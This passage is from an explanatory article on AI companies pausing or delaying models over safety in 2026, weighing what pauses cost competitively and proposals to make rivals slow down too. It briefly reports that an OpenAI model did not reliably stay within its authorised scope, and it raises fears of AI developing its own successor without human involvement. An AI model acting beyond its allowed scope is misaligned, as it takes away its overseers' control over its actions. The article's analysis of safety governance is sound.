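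According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI lost a product but still developed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By December, AISI had tested the new model, which solved AISI's hardest hacking simulation.

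Anthropic's largest delay came on 30 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. No particular incident prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, while smaller research projects continued.

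Anthropic was in a good position to wait. It had announced two new models on 9 November and raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public ten days later. On the day it announced the delay, its share price rose 15.9%. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

### What a pause costs

The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders. The pauses look quite different when measured against these two figures.

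| Delay | Share of seven weeks at the top | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September (11 days) | 22% | 9% |
| OpenAI, August (two weeks) | 29% | 11% |
| Both OpenAI pauses (25 days) | 51% | 21% |
| Anthropic, from November (at least six weeks) | 86% | 34% |

A two-week pause therefore uses up more than a quarter of a typical model's time in first place, but only about a ninth of the lead over open-weight models. A developer could take several such pauses and still stay ahead of models anybody can download, but it can delay very little if it wants to stay ahead of its closest commercial rival.

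These estimates are rough because a model's time at the top isn't the same as its developer's lead. Suppose two equally advanced companies take turns releasing models. Each will hold first place for a few weeks at a time, although neither is ahead in development. A company that delays a release by two weeks may then see no difference, or it may lose its entire turn in first place if its rival releases a model in those two weeks. A company's new model can also overtake its old one, which ends the old model's time at the top but not the company's lead.

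A pause may also delay the next model by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only part of their work, so the delay could be shorter. It could also be longer, because a significant number of OpenAI's projects had to wait in August until the company moved them to more secure systems. Both companies slowed down that summer, so they lost less ground to each other than to any developer that carried on.

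The faster AI is improving, the further a week's pause sets a developer back. If ability doubles every four months, a developer that stands still for six weeks ends up with 79% of the ability it would otherwise have had. If ability doubles every month, it ends up with 38%. METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Pauses are therefore setting developers back further, while developers also have more reason to want them.

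Amodei estimates slightly longer leads than Epoch AI's figures suggest. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, Anthropic's delay uses up 12% to 23% of an American lead over China, if Anthropic is the leader and China doesn't slow down.

### Attempts to share the cost

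If every developer paused for the same time, none would lose its place. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for a way to do this in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools so that people would have the option, but they didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

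Amodei went further in his September essay. He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.
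2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. On 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

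On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress turn some of this into law. He is most worried about AI that builds its own successor without human involvement, so he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. The wait would give people time to study the new model. Anthropic has begun trying this voluntarily, with a 14-day wait and an exemption for safety work.

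A law of this kind would protect a careful American company from American rivals but not from foreign ones. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up between 16% of a twelve-month lead and 49% of a six-month one. Every new generation would bring another wait, so a few waits could erase the lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people could keep working during the waits and foreign developers learn partly from American models. But the plan still depends on either slowing China by other means, such as limits on chip exports, or getting it to wait too.

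OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. OpenAI called for shared standards requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of ability. It complained that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it could not tell whether other developers followed comparable standards.

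OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so it doesn't yet answer OpenAI's own complaint.

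### Objections to slowing down

Some critics object to the people who would be in charge of the slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest developers to write the rules and use them to keep others out. The first point applies to any enforceable limit, since somebody has to enforce it. The second is a good reason to look closely at who drafts the rules, particularly as Anthropic and OpenAI would like the standards to resemble what they already do. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because Amodei's waiting period would mainly affect the companies furthest ahead.

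Governments have objected too. Romero reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Each side fears that a slowdown would leave it behind. The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while asking it to cooperate on safety. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

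Others doubt the motives. Romero mentions the theory that the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's sale of shares. The later delay makes this a little harder to believe, because it came after the sale and slowed the company down. But Amodei acknowledges that a reputation for safety can still be worth money. He relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers.

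Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that careful developers can make AI safe. MIRI, by contrast, wants a worldwide halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law but notes that Amodei never explains why he is confident that AI can be safe, or whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If his only concern were that authoritarian states might get there first, he ought to support such a pause.

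### Which measures bind rivals

A careful developer that slows down needs something that slows its rivals too. The measures for doing this differ considerably in whom they bind.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Whether it slows development |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause | Only that company, for as long as it chooses | Yes |
| The employees' letter | Nobody | No |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Only if the findings lead to a pause |
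| The White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Only if the findings lead to a pause |
| Audit laws in Illinois and California | The developers they cover | Only if the findings lead to a pause |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody, unless Congress passes it | Yes |
| OpenAI's ability thresholds | Nobody, unless developers agree | Yes |

Only the state laws bind a company that doesn't want to take part, and an audit mainly checks what a company is doing, not how fast it may go. Mowshowitz also suspects that required safety reports are easy to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it takes seriously. On the voluntary promises, he writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade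 secrets.

Developers are therefore free not to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was recovering from its second pause and Anthropic was about to begin its delay.
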